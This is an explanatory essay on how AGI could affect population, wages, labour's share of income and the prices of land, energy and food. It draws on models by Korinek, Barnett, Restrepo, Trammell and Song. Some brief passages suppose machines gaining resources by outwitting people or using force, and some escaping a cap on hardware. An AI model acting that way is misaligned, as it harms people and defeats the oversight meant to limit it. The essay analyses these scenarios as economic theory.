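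The population may peak sooner. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) adjusted the UN's figures for the latest birth registrations. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they found that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, while a stable population needs about 2.20. This gap is well within the margin of error, but the trend is clearer. Fertility has been falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, and Thailand is down to 0.87 children per woman. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at around nine billion in 2056.

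If fertility stays low, the population could fall steeply. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Long-term population projections* that if the whole world settled at 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, fewer than a billion people would be alive after 2340, even with a life expectancy of 100. A return to replacement fertility would stabilise the population at about 8 billion if it began in 2125, or at 2 to 4 billion if it began in 2175.

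AGI could raise or lower birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that long education, demanding careers and the unequal division of childcare make large families hard to raise. Machines that did people's jobs and helped with childcare would remove much of that difficulty. But Spears and colleagues expect the alternatives to having a child to keep improving, and abundance would also improve them.

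### Will large families inherit the Earth?

Some researchers think low fertility will correct itself, because people who want many children leave more descendants, who partly share their parents' preference. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this into the UN's projection method. Write *f* for the average number of children per woman and θ for the size of the family in which the average child grows up. θ is larger than *f*, because big families contain more of the children. If half of women have no children and half have four, *f* is two but every child grows up in a family of four. In countries where fertility has already fallen, they assume that every five years

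*f* rises by (*h*²/6)(θ − *f*),

where *h*² is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes, and 6 is the number of five-year steps in a generation. Studies of twins and families put *h*² at 0.2 to 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. With the spread of family sizes they assume, θ is always *f* + 1, so fertility rises by 0.05 every five years, or one child per woman each century. They project 12.4 billion people in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN method of the time.

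In this equation fertility can only rise, apart from random fluctuations. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that it has fallen in rich countries for half a century. They also show that a group with large families can shrink if too many of its children leave. Suppose each woman in the group has *F* daughters, and a fraction *p* of them also choose large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

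*p* × *F* < 1.

If women with large families have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of those daughters also have large families, each woman has an average of 0.96 daughters who do the same. Arenberg and colleagues also work through a case in which a quarter of the daughters from small families switch to large ones. The whole population still declines in that case, by a little over 1 per cent a generation.

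Large families are also getting smaller. Arenberg and colleagues found declining fertility in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries and in all 16 of the groups into which they divided Indian women. Religious American women born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children on average than those born in the 1940s. One of the researchers who made the 2018 projection later accepted, on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, that it was fair to question whether fertility would climb back above replacement.

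A rebound is therefore uncertain but still possible, because it would take only one group whose birth rate stayed high and whose children remained members. A group of one million growing by 1 per cent a year would reach ten billion in about 930 years. Such growth hardly matters for planning this century but matters a great deal to someone who hopes to live for thousands of years.

### If nobody grew old

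A cure for ageing would prevent most deaths, but *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) projects that the population would grow slowly. The projection starts with Sweden's population and birth rates in 2005 and assumes that nobody ages after sixty. Over a century, the population rises by 22 per cent, from 9.1 million to 11 million. The SENS/Methuselah Foundation, which promotes research against ageing, sponsored the work, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Reminder That Overpopulation Will Never Be an Issue*.

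Simple arithmetic supports the result. Suppose nobody ever dies, and each generation is *r* times as large as the one before. A first generation of *N* people then leads to a total of

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

If women have 1.5 children each, *r* is 0.75, and the total never exceeds four times the first generation.

If births instead held steady at about 132 million a year and nobody died, the population would grow by 13 billion a century. It would grow by the same number each year, rather than by the increasing numbers that a constant percentage produces. Even if everyone used 10 kilowatts, as people in rich countries do, it would take almost 300 trillion years for them to need the Sun's whole output. On Earth, a waste-heat limit of 1 watt per square metre would allow 51 billion such people, and the population would pass that in a little over three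 centuries.

Accidents would slow the rise. If one person in 1,000 died each year, roughly the death rate of Americans in their early twenties, the population would level off at about 132 billion. Most of those people would have to live in space or use less energy.

The birth rate is the least certain assumption in all these calculations, because a woman who stayed young for 500 years could raise a new family every century, and nobody knows whether she would want to.

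### Minds that multiply like software

A digital mind can start work as soon as someone copies it, while a human child needs about two decades. The number of digital minds can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers and power supplies. If a million digital minds used 100 watts each, as much as a human body, and their number doubled every year, they would use 510 terawatts after a little over 22 years, which is all that the same waste-heat limit allows. After 62 years they would need the whole output of the Sun. By comparison, the human population took 37 years to double in the mid-twentieth century, when it was growing unusually fast.

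Digital minds could multiply even if they did not want offspring. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes his point that an owner might copy a mind for one job and then switch the copy off, because copying would be so cheap. One participant argued that employers would only have to find some minds willing to copy themselves for low pay. Those minds would then multiply until the reluctant ones were a small minority.

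The owner of an AI system profits from running another copy as long as the copy's work is worth more than its hardware and electricity. Each copy slightly lowers the value of the next one's work, so copying for profit stops only when a new copy would earn no more than its upkeep. Malthus argued that population growth would likewise push human wages down to subsistence, but copying involves no hunger and doesn't take twenty years to produce a new generation.

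### Korinek's race

The economist Anton Korinek models this competition in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). He treats humans and machines alike, whereas most economics treats humans as the ones who choose and consume, and machines as tools. In the model, both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. Each population grows or shrinks by a factor that depends on its resources per member. At the subsistence level, *s*, this factor is one and the population is stable.

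Write *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ for the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ for how productive each kind is, and *T* for a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Total output is

*Y* = *T*^α (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α).

The bracket adds human and machine work, so either can replace the other. The exponent 1 − α is less than one, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before as more of them share the same *T*. In a competitive market, the owners of *T* receive a fraction α of output as rent.

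Machines multiply until one more of them adds only its own upkeep, *s*ₘ. At that point, one more human adds

*s*ₘ × *A*ₕ/*A*ₘ.

Engineers can keep lowering *s*ₘ and raising *A*ₘ, while the needs and abilities of an ordinary human body hardly change. The value of a person's work therefore falls towards zero and at some point drops below what a person needs to stay alive.

For example, suppose α is one third, and people without machines each produce one unit of output, just enough to live on. Then people introduce a machine that does a person's work on a tenth of the resources. Machines multiply until there are about 295 for each person, and output rises to 44 times its old level. The machines use 29.5 units per person, which leaves almost 15 for each human if the human population stays the same. Each person earns 0.1 of a unit from work, and the other 14.8 are rent on the fixed resource. People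 are about fifteen times richer than before if they own that resource, but if machines own it, people earn only a tenth of what they need to survive.

Machines that owned the resource could spend the rent on making more machines. Korinek argues that producers do not necessarily need human customers, since an economy in which machines produce only for one another can function in the model. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) adds that machines could gain resources lawfully, by being more productive or more patient savers, or unlawfully, by outwitting people or using force.

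Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to gain at first from cheap goods and trade, while machines compete mainly for things of little use to humans, such as silicon. Competition for land and energy becomes fierce later, once the machines have multiplied. A decade of rising human incomes would therefore be poor evidence that the surplus will last.

Korinek's model is less convincing about humans than about machines. It assumes, as Malthus did, that people with more resources have more children, but today's rich populations have few. People might therefore keep their gains instead of spending them on larger families. Low human fertility would not slow the copying of machines, however.

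### Three ways for humans to survive

Korinek proves that if machine productivity keeps growing, the human population and the value of human work both tend to zero unless humans keep all the ownership, machines have no use for the resources that human goods require, or machines cannot do without human work.

Under human ownership, people collect the 14.8 units of rent. The machines might belong to people, or they might be legally free but earn only their upkeep, which Korinek calls being "emancipated but broke". Human ownership protects humans as a group, but one family could own everything while everyone else starved. Korinek also suggests that rich people who enhance themselves, or corporations whose shareholders have little control over them, could compete with unenhanced people as the machines would. Unenhanced people could then be outcompeted even though humans nominally owned everything.

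Bostrom imagines most people in such a world as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". *Superintelligence 18* considers this unlikely if people own some capital, nobody takes it from them, and their numbers don't grow enormously. In the example above, the same resource could support about 16 times as many people at bare subsistence, so human ownership alone doesn't guarantee comfort if the population grows.

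It would also be enough if machines had no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human goods. This is unlikely, if only because machines need energy and solar farms compete with crops for land. The 640 square metres of wheat that feed one person would yield about 6.4 kilowatts as a solar farm, enough to run 64 machines at 100 watts each. Even if machines preferred to live near the Sun, where light is plentiful, someone would still want the wheat field as long as a solar farm on Earth earned more than it cost to build.

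The last exception applies only if machines need something that requires human work. AGI can by definition do every job, so no such work would remain. People may always prefer human singers, but singers can earn a living from this only while other people have money, and a machine economy can run without songs. A law could require a human signature before anyone switched on a new data centre, and the signatories could charge for it. Their income would then come from a legal privilege, which works much like ownership and lasts only as long as the law does.

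After AGI, then, ownership is the only one of the three that people could reasonably rely on. In the long run, it protects them only if something also limits the number of owners.

### Limits on reproduction and copying

Hanson argued in the reading-group discussion that universal abundance is possible only if people coordinate to strongly limit population growth. Such limits may never be necessary for humans, and they have caused great suffering where governments have imposed them, as China did with its one-child policy. Limits on digital minds would matter much more and might be easier to enforce. A copy of a digital mind is easy to hide as a file, but running it takes chips and power, and a large data centre gives off heat that satellites can detect. Governments could therefore cap hardware or energy use instead of counting minds.

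A small exception could undo the cap. If 1 per cent of machines escaped it and doubled every year, they would outnumber all the others in less than seven years. Every country would have to join, including those that expected to win a war or a market by staying out. Another participant in the discussion thought enforcement would most likely require a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single world authority that nobody can resist. Such an authority could stop the race, but everyone would then depend on its goodwill.

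### Making newcomers pay their way

Property rights could limit population growth without a cap on numbers. One proposal in the same discussion treats all the copies of one mind as a single family, with one shared vote and one shared basic income. A mind could copy itself as often as it liked, but the copies would have to live on the family's share. Another participant answered that a simple market economy already works this way. A family's decision to make more copies would not make anyone else poorer, and families that stayed small could stay rich.

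The scheme has a problem when a copy wants to leave. If the copy has changed enough to be effectively another person, forcing it to stay looks like slavery. But if every copy can leave and claim its own vote and income, a family can multiply at everyone else's expense. One suggested solution is a yearly quota of departures tied to economic growth, but this brings back a cap in another form.

A family that can't support its copies would have to switch some of them off. If digital minds are conscious, this could mean killing people for being poor. A humane society would probably support the copies instead, so its existing members would pay for them after all.

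Families that spend everything on growth would eventually have far more workers than families that live comfortably, and could also use them to hack, bribe, outvote or attack their neighbours. One sceptic in the discussion doubted that anyone knows how to let less efficient groups keep their share indefinitely, and unenhanced humans would be among the least efficient.

Even if property rights held forever, they would protect only people who own something. Billions of people now own little beyond their ability to work, and in Korinek's model their wages eventually fall below the cost of staying alive.

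## Could people still earn enough to live on?

In Korinek's race, human work ends up worth less than a person needs to stay alive. Other economists assume equally capable machines but conclude that people could earn at least as much after AGI as they do now. They disagree with Korinek mainly about whether land, energy or anything else in fixed supply will limit economic growth.

### What sets a wage

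Suppose five bakers make 500 loaves a day, and a sixth would raise the total to 560. The sixth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves, so the owner will pay that baker at most the value of 60 loaves. If the owner offers 40, a rival bakery can profit by offering 50, and the bidding continues until pay reaches about 60. The bakers are interchangeable, so all six earn this much. The other 200 loaves go to whoever owns the ovens and the building.

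Many employers face little competition and pay workers less than the value those workers add, but no firm that wants a profit will knowingly pay them more. Since wages depend on what one more worker adds, they can fall even while the economy produces more than ever.

### More workers on the same land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies this reasoning to AGI, starting from a standard formula for output:

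*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*.

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. *W* is land, or anything else that investment can't increase. The exponents add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. AGIs that can do any job count as labour, so building a billion of them has the same effect as adding a billion workers.

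The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, which works out as *a* × *Y*/*L*. If the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wage is proportional to

*A* × *L*^(−0.4) × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1.

| What grows 1,000-fold | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 63 times as high | 6% of its old level |
| Labour and capital | 501 times as high | 50% |
| Labour and capital, while technology doubles | about 1,000 times as high | 100% |
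| Labour, capital and land | 1,000 times as high | 100% |

In the second row, landowners collect 501 times as much rent, while each worker's pay halves. Labour's share of all income is still 60 per cent, but machines now do nearly all the labour, and their owners receive the pay for that work.

Barnett thinks the first row could describe the early years of AGI. Factories can make computer hardware quickly, but doubling the American railway network would take a very long time. If the number of AI workers grew rapidly, they might therefore have too little equipment to work with. This shortage would ease as the AIs built more.

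Better technology could also make up for the land shortage. With these exponents, wages hold steady if technology improves about a tenth as fast as labour and capital grow. If both doubled every year, technology would have to improve by 7 per cent a year, much faster than rich countries have sustained for long. But AGI could also do research, so Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years.

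He doubts this could last indefinitely. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once inventions became rare, each new machine would push wages down again. As in Korinek's model, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be far less than a person needs to live on.

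Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they might have income from investments, governments or charity.

The formula only weakly supports the shorter forecast. If labour and capital grew together, both would have to multiply ten billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth, even without technological progress. A wage crash within 20 years would therefore require either a severe shortage of equipment or a resource whose weight in the formula is much more than 10 per cent.

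But the formula may also be too optimistic, because it lets a fixed amount of land and energy support any number of machines. Under a waste-heat limit of 1 watt per square metre, the Earth could run only about 640 machines per person if each machine used 100 watts.

### Before machines can do everything

Wages could collapse while there are still some jobs that only people do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes far less computing than walking over rough ground. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks. The tasks depend on one another. For example, a hospital with excellent diagnoses can't treat more patients if nobody can move them between wards.

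Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Building more machines for the automated tasks helps workers, because it makes human work scarcer relative to machine work. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation.

People keep their advantage while the share of tasks that machines can do is below

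*K*/(*K* + *L*),

where one unit of capital does the work of one worker. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, the limit is 91 per cent. In one such example, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. Workers in that economy would have had every reason to feel safe shortly before the fall.

Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures.

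| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | None left after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None left after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

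With the paper's numbers, the wage falls in a collapse from about 1.40 to 0.5, or 36 per cent of its starting level. In the two AGI scenarios it stays there while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. The exact level means little, because it depends on how much capital it takes to replace a worker, which nobody knows yet.

These scenarios leave out fixed resources. When Korinek and Suh add one whose owners receive 10 per cent of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and by year 25 labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Automated research can instead raise wages, even after machines can do every task that people can, because it makes every worker and machine more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together, so they can't tell how long a research boom would keep wages up.

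Governments could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society keeps them human after machines can do them. In another simulation, a government slows automation from year 14 onwards, and wages grow indefinitely instead of collapsing. But the country gives up a growing share of what it could have produced, eventually almost all of it. Slowing automation is therefore a very expensive way to protect people's incomes if they could be paid some other way.

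### Earning what a machine would cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result. Suppose AGI can do all work, and only people and computing power are scarce. Write *Q* for the total amount of computing power, *H* for the number of people, *c* for the computing needed to replace one person, and *A* for the output from each unit of computing. Output is then

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*).

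One more person adds *A* × *c* to output, so that is the wage. A person is worth hiring because they free a machine to do something else. Building more computers raises output but doesn't change *A* × *c*, so wages stop growing but don't fall.

Better software doesn't necessarily reduce them either. If programmers cut the computing needed for every job to a tenth, *c* falls to a tenth, but each unit of computing now produces ten times as much.

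Some people might keep their present jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to grow, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks, and machines eventually do all of these, perhaps alongside people. Crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary, and people might keep these jobs because computers would earn their owners more doing other work. But these jobs can't pay more than it would cost to automate them, because if they did, someone would automate them.

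Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, but in a competitive economy people would already have taken advantage of any such gain.

The argument shows only that workers as a group are protected. As long as machines can't do a surgeon's work, surgeons may earn far more than it would cost to run a machine, but their pay drops suddenly once a machine can do the work.

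Even if wages don't fall, they become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion people would then provide less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and earn about as small a share of income. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI hardly anyone would notice, which is where Restrepo's title comes from.

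The hopeful result depends on the zone needing nothing except people. A real zone would also need fields, water and power, and would have to outbid whoever runs the machines for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages alone, but replies that wages and rent together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. This is true of humanity as a whole if humans keep their property, but it doesn't help people who own no land. Restrepo also expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy.

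Suppose energy is the scarce resource, hardware costs almost nothing, and a person does the work of one 100-watt machine. Their wage then buys about 100 watts of electricity. Making a person's food from electricity takes about 500 watts, even with efficient microbes, so they can't live on that wage. Someone who did the work of twenty such machines could live comfortably.

### Why comparative advantage isn't enough

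Many people object that there will always be work for humans because of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo. This principle holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on what it can make while giving up the least of other goods.

Suppose a person with a field can produce one meal or one haircut an hour, while a robot can produce 100 meals or 20 haircuts. Each haircut means five fewer meals if the robot does it, but only one fewer if the person does. If the person cuts hair for three meals a time, they earn 30 meals in ten hours instead of producing ten. The robot's owner also gains, because they give up three meals for a haircut instead of five.

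Now suppose a better robot can give 1,000 haircuts an hour. A robot haircut then costs a tenth of a meal, so nobody will pay a person more than that. The person is better off going back to farming, which still yields ten meals a day.

But farming requires the field. If the person rents it and loses it to a solar-farm company that offers the landlord more, the only work left is cutting hair, and ten hours of that earns at most one meal. The person then starves, even though both sides still gain from the trade, since one meal is better than none and the customer pays no more than a robot would cost.

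Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that trade leaves people no worse off than they would be working alone with what they own. That minimum could support a decent life for someone with good land, but someone who owns nothing might not be able to survive on it. Barnett makes the same point about wages, and notes that anyone can find a job if they will accept low enough pay.

### Would people pay extra for a human?

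Some goods need a human by definition. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but it can't give a concert by a human violinist. The Forethought essay by Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such things could, in theory, send nearly all income to workers. Take a person whose satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Human-made goods can never provide more than a small part of this person's satisfaction. But there are only so many hours of human work, while machines can keep making more.

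Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10*e*^(−*K*) for machine-made goods and *e*^(−*L*) for human-made ones. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending, so the share that goes to workers is

*Le*^(−*L*) / (*Le*^(−*L*) + 10*Ke*^(−*K*)).

If *L* stays at 1, this labour share is 9 per cent when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. Once people have plenty of everything machines can make, they would rather have a concert ticket than more of those goods.

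Trammell doubts that this will happen. Beaches and other natural resources are in limited supply too, and contests such as wars may absorb any amount of machinery, so spending could shift to those. New inventions also keep drawing spending away from human performance. Trammell imagines medieval Mongolian economists using the same formula to predict that people would one day spend nearly all their money on songs, but a thousand years later songs are still a negligible part of the economy. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's research on the United States. Richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to make, yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer, because companies found new uses for capital.

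Time is another obstacle. An evening at a human concert is an evening away from everything else. If *L* is the fraction of a person's time spent on human-made experiences and *N* is the quality of machine-made ones, satisfaction might be

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + *L*.

Once *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) is greater than 1, this person wants no human-made experiences, even free ones. Trammell compares this person to rich passengers who prefer self-driving taxis and wouldn't take a taxi with a human driver even if it were free.

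People still pay to watch humans play chess, though computers play far better. But wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of the American economy. Shared equally among all Americans, they would come to less than $600 each a year. The sector would have to grow enormously to support everyone, and a few stars might earn most of the money.

Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls. If output rose a hundredfold while workers' share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. Trammell predicts that the share will approach zero but takes no firm position on wages.

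### Wages and jobs now

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of the country's total income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970. In 2026 it is on course to fall below half for the first full year since 1929, when it was 49.5 per cent, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. Another official measure of workers' share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947. It stayed between about 62 and 65 per cent for most of the post-war period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026).

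This decline began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s, too early for AI to explain most of it. Economists usually blame a mix of cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions and the rise of very large firms that employ few people. AI may have contributed to the recent fall by taking over tasks from highly paid workers, but nobody has measured how much.

AI can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. In Taiwan, which makes much of the world's AI hardware, employees' share of output fell to a record low of 41.27 per cent in 2025, according to the news site 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*. Taiwanese officials point out that electronics firms use a lot of expensive equipment and relatively little labour. As those firms grow faster than the rest of the economy, the national labour share falls.

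The labour share also leaves out some of what workers receive. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) points out that households have other sources of income, such as rent. In national accounts, rental income includes the net income homeowners would receive if they rented out their homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, American rental income rose by 92 per cent, wages and salaries by 68 per cent, and dividends and interest by 52 per cent. Companies kept most of the growth in profits, but those profits still belong to shareholders and tend to make their shares more valuable, so these figures don't show that workers kept pace with owners.

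Over the longer run, pay has risen even as its share fell. The Hindustan Times article reports that since 2000, American output per hour has risen by 66 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, by 25 per cent. Part of the gap comes from using different measures of inflation for the two figures.

Recent figures are worse. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and pay rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.5 to 4 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*. One economist in the article suspects that AI is holding pay down, but others blame high prices and workers' weak bargaining power. Unemployment was only 4 per cent, but it had fallen because people stopped looking for work.

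Low unemployment shows that machines haven't yet made most human work worthless, but it can't show which model of AGI is right. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse, and in Restrepo's, wages can rise while the labour share falls.

American averages are also a poor guide to how people who already earn close to subsistence would fare. If wages everywhere fell to 36 per cent of their present level, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, most Americans could still buy food at today's prices, but many of the world's poorest workers could not.

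## Would necessities become too expensive?

People with steady incomes could still go without food or shelter if prices rose far enough. Machines could raise the prices of food, housing and heating by using the land and power needed to provide them, even if most manufactured goods became almost free.

### Cheap robots, dear land

Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that relative prices are what matter, and that these can't all fall. He is replying to people in Silicon Valley who expect AGI to make everything much cheaper. If the price of a robot falls from ten tonnes of wheat to one, the price of a tonne of wheat rises from a tenth of a robot to one robot. He thinks computers, robots and human work may become relatively cheap, while housing, energy and food become relatively expensive. This would be bad for people who rely on wages to buy food.

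The two groups differ in whether investment can produce more of them. It can produce more AI chips, for example, but not more land in the middle of a city. When Korinek wrote, an advanced AI chip cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make it, but he was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years.

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that expensive land could leave workers worse off even if their pay still bought as many manufactured goods as before. In a city with jobs at the centre, rich landowners could take the best locations, and workers would have to live further out and commute longer. AGI would weaken this example by ending the commute, but people would still compete to live near friends or the sea.

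The law can also make a necessity expensive. Korinek notes that patents make some life-saving medicines too expensive for many people, even though the medicines cost very little to make. Governments could change that without finding any more land or energy.

Machines could make bread more expensive by making farmland more valuable for other uses. Suppose a hectare yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $250 a tonne, or $875 in total. As a solar farm, the same hectare would generate about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $26,000 at 3 cents each. If panels and other equipment cost nearly that much per year, the landowner has little reason to switch. But if robots halved the cost of the equipment and the price of electricity stayed the same, the landowner would keep about $13,000 a year. To match that, a farmer would have to sell wheat for at least $3,700 a tonne. The cost of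 the wheat that feeds one person for a year would then rise from $56 to about $830, more than the annual income of someone living on $2 a day.

For necessities to become too expensive, machines would have to use a great deal of power. As long as builders can put solar panels in deserts and transmit the electricity to buyers, cheaper panels should make electricity cheaper, and most wheat fields would not be converted to solar farms.

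### Where the savings go

Land rents also depend on what people do with the money they save on cheap goods. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with a machine-made good, a fixed-supply good such as land, and a general resource that people can use directly or turn into machine-made goods.

Write *M* for the total amount of the general resource, *q* for the amount that goes into one machine-made good, and *X* for the number of those goods. Making them takes *qX*, which leaves *M* − *qX* for people to use directly. Song assumes that people divide the rest of their spending between the fixed good and the general resource in the ratio β to γ, which reflects how much they value each. The total rent on the fixed good is therefore

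*R* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*).

Suppose people value the two equally, so β = γ, and *M* is 100. If machine-made goods absorb 60 units, 40 are left, and people spend 40 on the fixed good. If better machines cut the amount absorbed to 20 units, spending on the fixed good doubles to 80. The amount of land stays the same, so each plot costs twice as much. The rent doesn't use up any of the 100 units, because landowners receive it as income and spend it again.

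Rent rises only if total spending on machine-made goods falls. Suppose people spend 60 on these goods and 40 on rent, and then the price of the goods halves. If people buy 50 per cent more of them, spending on the goods falls to 45 and rent rises to 55. If they buy twice as many, both amounts stay the same. If they buy three times as many, spending on the goods rises to 90 and rent falls to 10.

Song shows that the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. Automation raises rents if having 1 per cent more of these goods lowers the value of the next one by more than 1 per cent, and reduces rents if the value falls by less than that. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, as Keynes expected, they would therefore bid up the price of land.

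The paper is purely theoretical, and its numbers come from simulations. In one simulation, machines become 100,000 times more productive in an economy where the price of the fixed good cannot exceed 10. The price rises by 7.1 if people tire of machine-made goods quickly and falls by 3.7 if they tire of them slowly.

Higher rents need not hurt tenants. The danger is that rents rise while tenants' own income falls. Suppose 100 people each have one unit of the general resource and one of them owns no land. In the example where rent doubles, machine-made goods take 0.2 of that person's unit instead of 0.6, so they can spend twice as much on rent. They can rent as much land as before and have twice as much of the general resource left to use. But if they lost half their income to other people at the same time, they could rent less than two-fifths as much land as before.

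Song's main model assumes that making goods takes no land, so it leaves out one reason to worry about machines. If factories and solar farms also needed land, people who bought many more machine-made goods would drive up rents instead of lowering them. The model also has only one good in fixed supply and assumes high rents don't lead anyone to create more of it, for example by draining a marsh.

### What could keep prices down

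A resource in fixed supply doesn't have to stay expensive. Song also simulates an economy with a fixed stock of computers and constant demand for their output. As each computer becomes more productive, the rent on the whole stock falls from 64 to almost nothing. Rent stays high only if total output has a hard limit and people still want more. Similarly, farmland could become cheap if each hectare yielded far more food and people ate no more than they do now.

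High rents encourage inventions that save land. Korinek and Stiglitz consider an economy in which machines can do all work and land is the main limit on growth. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, landowners' share of income rises, so inventors earn more from finding ways to use less land. In the long run, all technological progress in this economy saves land. Korinek gives the example of skyscrapers. The decent-living budget includes 15 square metres of floor space per person. With that much space each, ten billion people could live in ten-storey buildings covering about half the area of Belgium. Housing everyone therefore takes little land, though some locations would still be much more popular than others.

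Making food without farmland would limit how much machines could raise food prices. If microbes can make one person's food with a continuous 500 watts of electricity, that person's food would take about 4,400 kilowatt-hours a year. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $130, far less than the $830 for wheat in the example above. Equipment would add to the cost, but robots could make the equipment cheaper too. The price of food would then depend mainly on the price of electricity.

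Machine owners could far outbid people for electricity. If a 100-watt machine does work worth $20 an hour, its owner could pay up to $200 per kilowatt-hour before the power cost more than the work was worth. But owners won't have to pay that much while someone can build another solar farm and sell the power profitably for a few cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity becomes very expensive only when builders can't keep up with demand, or when a constraint such as a waste-heat limit stops them from adding more.

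Korinek suggests that high land prices might eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth. If running a data centre in orbit cost the same as running one on Earth with power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its owner wouldn't pay more than that for power on Earth. At that price, the kilowatt of continuous power needed for one person's food and a very frugal modern life would cost about $880 a year. Most people in rich countries could easily afford this, but someone with no income could not.

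### Data centres and electricity bills

A new data centre can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of the cost. If a data centre raises sales by a quarter and the grid needs no new equipment, that share falls to 8 cents.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found this pattern in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Data centre companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look as if they lower prices. To avoid this bias, the researchers used the 1947 interstate highway plan. Internet cables often follow the highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres for reasons unrelated to power prices. The researchers estimate that doubling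 a state's data centre capacity cut household electricity prices by 3.5 per cent, though the true figure could be between 1.4 and 12.1 per cent. They warn that the effect could reverse if utilities can't build fast enough.

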